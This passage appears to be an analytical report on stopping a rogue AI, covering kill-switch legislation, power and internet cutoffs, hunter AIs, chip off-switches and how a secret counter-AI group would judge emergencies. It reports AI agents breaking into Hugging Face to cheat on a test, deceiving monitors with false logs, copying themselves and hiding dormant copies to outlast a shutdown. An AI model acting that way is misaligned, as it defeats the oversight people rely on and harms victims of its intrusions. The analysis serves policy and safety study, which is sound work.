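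Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that the bill was urgent because advanced models were already breaking into other companies. The report of the interview, which his office reproduced, mentions further incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which also happened during cybersecurity tests. The sponsors' best examples of the danger are therefore the kind of incident that their bill may exempt. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a system gets out of its test environment.

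The bill would help most when a rogue AI is running on its developer's own servers and the developer refuses to act. The bill would be harder to extend to stolen or downloaded copies, which the developer's kill switch does not reach.

### What other countries have done

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding provisions for stopping it in only seven. Three of those seven apply to an AI system that is already running. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but no public authority has the right to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, so no particular agency is responsible. Vietnam divides the work most clearly. After a serious incident, companies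 must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

According to Perez, Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026. In September its government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The headline comes from a remark objecting that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligences "created in the US". Yudkowsky makes the same point about Iceland.

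This is a good argument for an international agreement but a weaker one against a national legal power. An American-made system could run in a British data centre, or a copy could escape to one. In either case, a British order would be the quickest lawful way to reach the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so even a country that builds no advanced AI may have many places where such a system could run.

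### Who may order a stop, and on whose knowledge

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem look like an engineering one. Before anyone can use a switch, the law has to settle who may stop a system, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence. The law also has to account for what is technically possible.

An AI agent is hard to stop with a single order because different parties usually control its parts. The model produces instructions, and an ordinary program carries them out by calling on other services. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone blocks one tool, the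 program may find another. No law that Perez examined covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent at several places at once.

The Kill Switch Act would leave this gap open, because its orders go to the company that operates the AI and not to the firms that supply the computers. Perez also objects that the Act responds to past incidents instead of imminent harm. That is only partly fair, since a system that hides its actions from a monitor could trigger an order before it hurts anyone.

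The evidence for stopping an AI system nearly always comes from the company that would lose most if it were stopped. Under the EU's law, a hospital or bank that notices a dangerous fault must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. Railways and airlines also know more about their equipment than regulators do, but the law has developed ways to question what they say, including compulsory reports and independent accident investigators. Perez found nothing comparable for AI.

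In the July breach, the victim knew about the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Under the Kill Switch Act, the 15-day reporting limit would have started only once OpenAI became aware. The department could investigate on its own initiative and listen to a victim, but the victim would have no formal right to request an order or receive an answer.

Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories classified them under rules he had fixed in advance, and he kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible but did not happen, cases such as deepfakes and fraud usually lacked someone with clear authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents more often lacked the technical means.

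The 80% figure is weak evidence of how well people stop AI in general. A database of harm leaves out most cases in which someone stopped a system in time, and many of its entries involve false images or biased decisions rather than anything like a rogue AI. The finding about agents is more relevant, because if the technical means are usually missing, a new power to give orders will not help much until companies are also required to build the means to carry them out.

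Perez proposes such a duty for everyone who controls a point where a system can be stopped. He would also let a public authority give emergency orders to cloud companies and other suppliers, and would have the firms agree on a plan before they deploy an agent. Reports of serious incidents would go to the authority and the provider at the same time, so that the provider does not hear first. If a customer had credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned answer by a set date.

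### Cutting the power

If every other method fails, the government could try to cut off a data centre's electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that American officials could not do this quickly within the law. They place it at the end of a series of six steps:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
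| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
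| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many firms have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The authors focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that people can find. They think officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a true emergency for civilisation, and cutting the power would probably be useless if the AI could quickly move elsewhere.

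In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts in the firm's name, demands payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot shut it down because the licence gave it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

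The Kill Switch Act would be little help here. The firm is probably too small to meet the revenue test, and the developer would have no means to obey an order. Under existing law, if the companies involved did not act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, officials may not know where the agent is running, or backup power may keep the data centre going, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. They also find several legal and institutional uncertainties about who could act and how. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for cutting off an industrial site at once because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually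 order the cutoff, but by then the agent could have copied itself.

An AI could also cause several failures on purpose. It might deceive the people who would order a shutdown or break into the computers that carry the order. Treating the six steps as independent safeguards is risky because a capable system could try to defeat all of them together.

Supporters of a counter-AI group could cite much of the Brown report, which describes a rogue AI that no official can quickly stop even though its machines are known. But a private group, like the officials, would have to find the agent, and the agent would still have backup generators if the group cut the grid connection. The group could, however, avoid the wait for legal permission. Congress could shorten that wait by passing a law, and the owners of the hospitals and data centres would then at least know who was allowed to act.

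### Speed and restraint

Public law looks slow compared with the technical tools. OpenAI's Control Room can halt a model's output in under a minute, and Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Kill Switch Act gives companies up to 15 days just to report an incident. The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days.

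The comparison is a little unfair, because public officials do not need to make every decision. The law can require companies to install automatic stops and to use them when certain alarms go off. Officials would then step in when a company refused, missed the danger or did not control the machines. A court can also authorize action in advance, as judges have done for removing malware from private computers.

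Giving more people the power to stop something does not ensure that they will use it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June, when they saw strange behaviour and let the test continue. In both cases, the people present could have acted at once without breaking any law. A secret group would have the same weakness if its members were unsure what they were seeing.

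Shutting down a rogue AI abruptly could also hurt people it had not affected, because hospitals, banks and water companies may depend on the system. The Kill Switch Act would make the secretary consider this risk when writing the rules. Perez would go further and require essential services to keep operating at a minimum level without the AI. He would also build delays into some actions, such as large payments and deletions, so that people had time to intervene before the damage became permanent.

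One proposal would help officials respond quickly by equipping chips with a control that stops them unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. An official who was unsure could then let the permission lapse. But whoever controlled the renewals would have power over an enormous amount of ordinary computing, and a mistake or a hacked renewal system could shut that computing down.

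### How a public switch could be abused

The American government has already shown that it can stop an AI model quickly without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which was the same model as its restricted Mythos 5 but with filters that sent dangerous requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to a news report that Perez cites.

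The government pointed to a known way round the filters but disclosed no specific finding about national security. It did not publish the order or state its legal basis. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a new filter to block the weakness.

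The officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no good way to check. If a government can remove a widely used product in an afternoon without publishing its reasons, it could do the same to a company that had annoyed it. A kill switch law might make such removals easier by giving officials a power designed for them.

The triggers in the Kill Switch Act are broad enough to make this a serious worry. Perez cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every advanced model tried to cheat. The Act exempts tests, but if models behave similarly in ordinary use, a secretary looking for a system that had pursued an unintended goal would usually find one easily. The order would have to be proportionate, and a court could review it. In the meantime the company would have to obey, and freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public material it had given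 the department.

Officials might also fail to use the power when they should. They would depend on companies for much of their evidence, and a company with friends in government could persuade them that an incident was harmless. An AI or a criminal might send a false order. In one experiment that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A public switch would need a reliable way to verify orders, and the AI should have no part in checking them.

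These dangers do not make a secret group preferable, since it could make the same mistakes or serve the same private interests without having to publish an order or answer a petition. The June episode is also an argument for better law. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government already has this power in practice, and a good statute would both confirm and limit it.

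The Kill Switch Act does part of this by naming the official, listing the triggers and allowing an appeal. Its most obvious omission is an expiry date. A mistaken order would stay in force until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, and the 60-day limit applies to the company's petition, not to the court's decision. Perez would require every emergency order to state the reasons for it and what the company must do to restart. Each order would also end after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and none of these requirements would delay the first order.

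## Could anyone disable an AI that has spread worldwide?

No single order could reach every copy of an AI that had spread to dozens of countries. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do in that case, alone and at short notice.

Vermeer assumed that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can keep running without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. That left three options that might work worldwide without long negotiations: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

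No AI has yet spread as in Vermeer's scenario, but some of the abilities it would need now exist. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that freely downloadable models had broken into simple test targets and copied themselves onto them. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), compared two earlier studies of self-copying that reached opposite conclusions. Neither had shown sustained self-copying without human help against realistic obstacles.

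### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends a surge of voltage through wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. In 1962 an American test 250 miles above the Pacific knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Vermeer considered whether the United States could use such pulses to destroy the computers, power supplies and communications that a rogue AI needs.

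The pulse would first have to damage enough of the right equipment, and nobody knows whether it would. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the best-protected buildings. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out what a pulse would do is to set one off.

The country would also need enough weapons. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

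15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

He calls this an extreme example, and the number would fall if a smaller area or a weaker pulse were enough. But covering a tenth of the land helps only if the AI's machines are there, and covering all of it at the same rate would take 1,500 detonations. If defenders knew where the machines were, they could probably use something much less destructive. Vermeer suggests cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region.

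He also assumes that the pulses would hurt the AI more than they hurt humanity. But they could wreck the electricity grid and the computers and telephones that people would need to fight back, while an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first. His fourth assumption is that nuclear-armed countries would not retaliate, even though the operation would look exactly like a first strike to them. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, and concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

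### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. Vermeer looked at the systems that direct internet traffic, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical links between networks. He found serious obstacles in each case, mostly because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail.

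The American government would have to gain control of many organisations almost simultaneously, a large share of them abroad. It would also have to assume that the AI could not find another way through, which is doubtful. Website names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI might do without them or set up new routes through machines it controlled. Physical disconnection would be difficult because there are so many connections to cut, including more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful time.

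Even a partial shutdown of the internet would do great harm. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry depend on it, and the damage would grow with each day it was down. The shutdown would also leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the work.

Vermeer concludes that interfering with the internet might slow or contain an AI for a time but would not get rid of it. Containment could still be useful, and Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that authorities could disrupt an AI without disconnecting everything. He accepts that the AI would probably keep spreading.

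### AI built to hunt AI

The remaining option is to release another AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Digital vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. But the rogue AI might find and use the switch, and Vermeer suggests that in a bad enough emergency the designers might leave it out. People would then have no way to stop the program from copying itself.

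The hunter is the more promising idea, but it has a more basic problem. To be useful, it has to be good at breaking into computers, able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and under human control throughout. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. A rogue AI can act the moment it sees an opening, so a hunter that needs a person to approve each step may always arrive too late. If its makers let it choose its own targets, change its methods and copy itself freely, it can keep up, but they will have released a second AI with most of the abilities that made the first one dangerous. They would also be less likely to notice if it began to pursue something else. Having another AI restrain the hunter does not solve this, because any effective restraint also slows the hunter down.

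A rogue AI has to gather computing power from machines it has broken into, while an AI sent to hunt it could have whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunting AI under control, provided that an AI's ability really depends on how much computing power it has.

A company that found a hunter deleting files on its servers would try to remove it, like any other intruder. If the makers announced how to recognise the hunter, the rogue AI could imitate it. A hunter would probably harm bystanders less than a pulse or a shutdown would, but the harm could be serious if the hunter misjudged what it had found on a hospital's computers.

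Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with the study's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

Vermeer also suggests combining the options, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, with the pulse as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with each other, because hunters travel over the networks that a shutdown would cut, and their advantage in computing power depends on data centres that a pulse might damage.

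He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that planning with other countries beforehand would allow better choices, and that prevention matters most. He told Vox that in such a case "we have only bad options left to us", though he thinks an extinction-level AI catastrophe is improbable. The study is preliminary and examines only three options, so it does not prove that nothing could work. But the United States has nuclear weapons, legal power over many of the world's largest technology companies and a large intelligence service. If it would probably fail alone, a small group without any of these is in a much worse position.

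### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

Gruetzemacher's framework covers smaller emergencies as well as global ones. He reviewed the RAND study and draws on it, so the two works are not fully independent. He divides the response into two stages. *Containment* stops the AI from operating freely by taking away what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. *Threat neutralisation* removes the AI itself, or whatever else caused the emergency. It has to come before anyone lifts the restrictions, because otherwise restoring the power or the network would bring the danger back.

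He also distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately works against people. In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another too quickly for anyone to follow. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

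He recommends deliberate escalation against an AI that resists. Officials approve each harsher step, with more senior officials approving the more damaging ones, and every step stays in force until officials have checked that the AI is under control. An automatic reset would be a mistake because the AI could wait for it.

His three classes of severity apply to both kinds of emergency:

| Class | Against an AI that resists | After an accident |
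|---|---|---|
| 0: measures affect at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that a person must approve |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

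In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an agent running in a single data centre has access to outside networks. It writes and distributes malicious software that exploits several unknown flaws. Someone notices, and staff end the agent's run. The developer then either stops testing the model or moves the tests somewhere more secure. This is Class 0, because nobody had to restrict anything beyond one data centre. The malicious software is still in circulation, though, and its victims have to clean up after it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that turning off the original system may not stop a process that other people and systems have already carried further.

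Suppose instead that the agent had copied itself to several cloud companies before anyone noticed. Ending the original run would no longer be enough. Authorities might have to take Class 1 measures, closing groups of data centres and cutting parts of the network, and businesses with no connection to the AI would lose their services. If copies then reached large numbers of ordinary devices and people were about to lose control of their institutions, leaders might consider Class 2. Gruetzemacher would require extremely strong evidence and the highest political approval for Class 2, because a sudden loss of electricity could threaten the food, water and medical care of billions of people.

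His test for moving up a class is that the harm from the AI should be roughly as great as the harm from the stronger measures. This is a sensible guard against panic, but officials would have to count expected harm as well as harm already done. A capable AI might do very little damage while it was spreading, and Class 1 measures might no longer work by the time the visible losses justified them.

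Accident and resistance are also hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, so they were not trying to overthrow human control, but the break-in was not caused by a technical fault either. Gruetzemacher admits that his framework does not explain how responders would distinguish the two. His classes are also not quite settled, since he lists the use of another AI under Class 0 but elsewhere assigns Vermeer's version to Class 1.

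He thinks the hunter AI would be too slow to contain an emergency, because it cannot immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on. He sees a better use for it after containment, when it might help find any remaining copies.

### Why nobody could be sure it was over

A rogue AI that expected a shutdown could prepare for one. Gruetzemacher imagines it hiding parts of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that would restart it once the restrictions ended. Until then the hidden parts would do nothing, so a monitor would have no suspicious behaviour to detect. The restarted AI might also have learned from its first failure.

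A search would have to be almost perfect to find every copy of the AI. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy. If there are 100 copies, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so they will probably miss at least one. This assumes that the chance of finding each copy is independent of the others. If the AI hid every copy in the same clever way, the investigators might find none of them. They couldn't distinguish that result from success, because they wouldn't know how many copies there had been.

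Gruetzemacher expects that restrictions cutting digital infrastructure for days could break supply chains, so governments would be under great pressure to reopen the networks. He thinks the only certain remedies are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment, and he doubts that people would accept either unless the damage had already been enormous. A more practical measure is for data centres to restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while engineers check them. He also wants countries to build up food supplies and other reserves now, so that leaders are able to use strong measures and keep them in place.

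This stage would be especially difficult for a secret group. Even if it deleted every copy it found, it could not check most of the world's computers. It also could not ask owners to report what they had found, or tell the public that it was safe to reconnect.

### What remains for a secret group

The hunter AI is the only one of Vermeer's three options that a private group could realistically attempt. Such a group has no nuclear weapons, and network companies have no reason to obey it. But its hunter would lack the main advantage Vermeer's has unless the group owned large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide.

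Small local measures are much more likely to succeed, but others are better placed to take them. Gruetzemacher thinks that without major new regulation, AI developers are probably the only ones who can keep an AI that resists control from getting past Class 0. Hosting companies can disconnect their own machines, and authorities can order them to, though legal obstacles and backup power may cause delays.

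A prepared group could matter most in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a highly capable AI has escaped but before it has made enough copies to be safe. During that time it still depends on a few machines that somebody could identify, and a delay of a few hours might be too long. This is a good reason to have skilled people ready to act, but it only weakly supports keeping the group secret. The group would first have to learn where the AI was, most likely from the developer or the host, who would need to know whom to call. If the group found out first, telling the host would usually be quicker than breaking in.

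After that, the response depends on cooperation. Gruetzemacher says no single country could manage a widespread incident without getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty. Vermeer expects authorities would have to rely on jointly planned local, regional and national measures. That means agreeing in advance who will disconnect what, how to confirm that a warning is genuine and when to reconnect. A secret group can't take part in these preparations without revealing itself.

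Supporters could reply that a group can be useful without defeating the AI everywhere. Gruetzemacher's framework includes a swarm of fairly weak agents that are hard to remove mainly because there are so many. Volunteers who cleared some of these agents from badly protected machines would reduce the damage, even if others remained. But this is ordinary security work on a large scale, and the machines' owners could ask for it openly.

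### Controls built into chips

Disabling such an AI would be easier if AI chips needed regular permission to run. Mark Nitzberg described the idea to Hall as a signal that must reach each data-centre chip every minute, or the chip stops. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that whoever has the chip can block a stop signal, so letting permission expire is the only dependable way to switch the chip off remotely.

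*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out a detailed design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip would control operations the chip cannot do without. Each circuit creates a random number and sends it to an authority, which returns a licence signed for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every authorised operation uses up some of the allowance, and that part of the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence is useless because the random number is new each time. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Even 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip.

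This would help a great deal against an AI running on smuggled or hidden chips, which a shutdown order could not reach. It would help less against one on rented machines, because those chips would be receiving valid licences. The authority would have to know which chips to cut off, or cut off very many. Petrie's design also does not cover ordinary computers, and it is meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a rogue AI might need far fewer.

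Petrie would have chip licences last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate computing, but a rogue AI could do a lot in that time. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop the AI almost at once, but a brief fault might stop everything else too. The signing keys would also be a valuable target, because anyone who stole them could license chips without limit. If every copy were lost, the chips could never run again. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving chips several kinds of protection in case someone breaks one. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show why chips need more than one kind.

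None of this could be ready soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such off-switches as still needing research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. Even if work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, that would mean late 2031 at the earliest. Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced chips are. Its cosponsor Bill Foster reported that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, had privately called this feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location checks might help find smuggled hardware, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the version it supports could not switch a chip off.

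NVIDIA opposes kill switches, noting in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets one party disable their chips. He mentions proposals to share the power among several countries, but says nobody has designed one in detail.

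Chip controls would therefore make a worldwide stop more feasible, but still not a task suited to a secret group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the controls would need a central authority and probably a law or treaty requiring manufacturers to install them. A chipmaker or a government could instead try to hide a switch in the chips, which is perhaps the most plausible way for a few people to gain secret power over AI worldwide. But customers can take chips apart and examine them, and finding even one hidden switch would confirm the Chinese regulators' suspicions.

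### A group with a much stronger AI

The hunter's dilemma is worst when the two AIs are evenly matched, because any restriction might then decide the contest. If the hunter were far more capable, its makers could require human approval for important steps and still win. A group with such an AI, and good reason to trust it, would be a serious exception to Vermeer's pessimism. It would be in a similar position to the developer in Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act, although stopping one escaped AI is a much smaller task than stopping every other project.

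The group would almost certainly be a leading AI company or a state, since few others could build the AI or pay for the computing power. Its AI would also have to be stronger than the one that had escaped, which might be a developer's newest, unreleased model, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

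## Would a small group recognise a real emergency?

A group with an AI strong enough to defeat a rogue AI would still have to decide when to use its own. It might attack a harmless system, or wait while a dangerous one spread. Such a group has no track record, so the evidence comes from probability theory, research on how groups decide, past military false alarms and exercises in which officials acted out an AI crisis.

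### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, a harmful action becomes more likely as their number grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen think the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. They also give a real case from nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting "little harm", and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

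Suppose an action has a true value of −1, meaning that it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this. Each party makes an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if its estimate is positive. A single party will act wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With *N* parties whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

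1 − (1 − 0.159)ᴺ.

This comes to 58% for five parties and 82% for ten. The harm occurs because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even though nobody in the example is selfish or careless and the estimates are right on average.

*N* is the number of parties that can act alone. A counter-AI group that keeps its tools under joint control counts as one party, but if ten members each have a copy of the tools, it counts as ten. Similar groups in other countries would add to *N*, and if they were all secret, none would know how large *N* was. Fear of the others could also make each group hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this pattern among AI developers, who race to be first because each believes its rivals would be less careful.

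The curse is weaker if the parties allow for it. A sensible party would ask why nobody else had acted, and conclude that the others had probably seen a reason not to. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what happens if everyone reasons this way. Suppose 15 parties each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether an action is good, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If they simply follow their own judgement, a harmful action is 99% likely to go ahead. If they reason as well as possible without talking to each other, each party that favours the action takes it only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful action falls to about 43%. A majority vote would cut that chance to about 2%.

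In ordinary life, other people usually catch the mistakes of an over-optimistic person. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, and who can safely pass it on because later trials are meant to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with future AI. A group that secretly wiped other people's machines would have deliberately removed these later checks.

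### Vetoes, votes and like-minded members

One obvious precaution is to require everyone's consent. This prevents almost all harmful actions, but it also blocks many useful ones. Suppose five people each judge the harmful action above, and then a useful one with a true value of +1:

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may act | 58% | Almost always |
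| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and his co-authors treat the veto as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic person now decides. Unanimity can work even worse if people vote strategically. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who know that their vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. A doubtful juror may then assume that the others have good evidence of guilt and vote with them. In the model, the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury gets larger.

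The 97% that makes a majority vote look best for a small group depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as the same misleading report, a majority approves the harmful action about 11% of the time instead of 3%. Adding members would not solve this, because even a very large group would be wrong about 8% of the time. If the members share all their errors, a group of five is no more accurate than one person.

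Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Independent opinions?* (2013) that the independence of people's opinions depends on how they influence each other and on what evidence they all see. A counter-AI group would have trouble with both. It would recruit people who already believed that rogue AI was an urgent danger and that the authorities would fail to stop it. To stay secret, it would also have to limit whom its members could consult. Andrew Critch worries that such a group would treat a doubter as a traitor, which would make honest disagreement even less likely.

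Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with each other, and people from conservative Colorado Springs did the same. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that opinions also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously. Engineers reading computer logs might do better than people discussing politics, but they would also need judgement to decide whether an odd log is the start of a catastrophe, and shared fears would have the most influence on that decision.

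### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one suspicious case in 1,000 is a real emergency, and that a detector catches 99% of real emergencies but also gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

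99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, because nobody knows the true rate. AI agents escape from tests more often than people once expected, but very few of those escapes would require an outside group to attack other people's computers.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If another, equally accurate detector also raises the alarm, the chance of a real emergency rises from 9% to 91%. A colleague looking at the same screen does not provide an independent check.

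The American military has often had to judge whether a missile warning was real. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what the warning system was displaying, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?*. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to show a possible attack, and five more to assess a threat, but there was no attack. In November 1979 someone accidentally fed data simulating a massive Soviet strike into the warning computers. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert.

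Commanders cancelled that alert because two separate warning systems showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. A small group would find it hard to build several independent ways of detecting a rogue AI. Developers and hosting companies have the best evidence, and a secret group could not easily ask them to confirm an alarm.

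### How the threat of extinction lowers the threshold

An alarm that is only 9% likely to be real may still justify action. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *B* the benefit of acting rightly and *C* the cost of acting wrongly. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *C* gives

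*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

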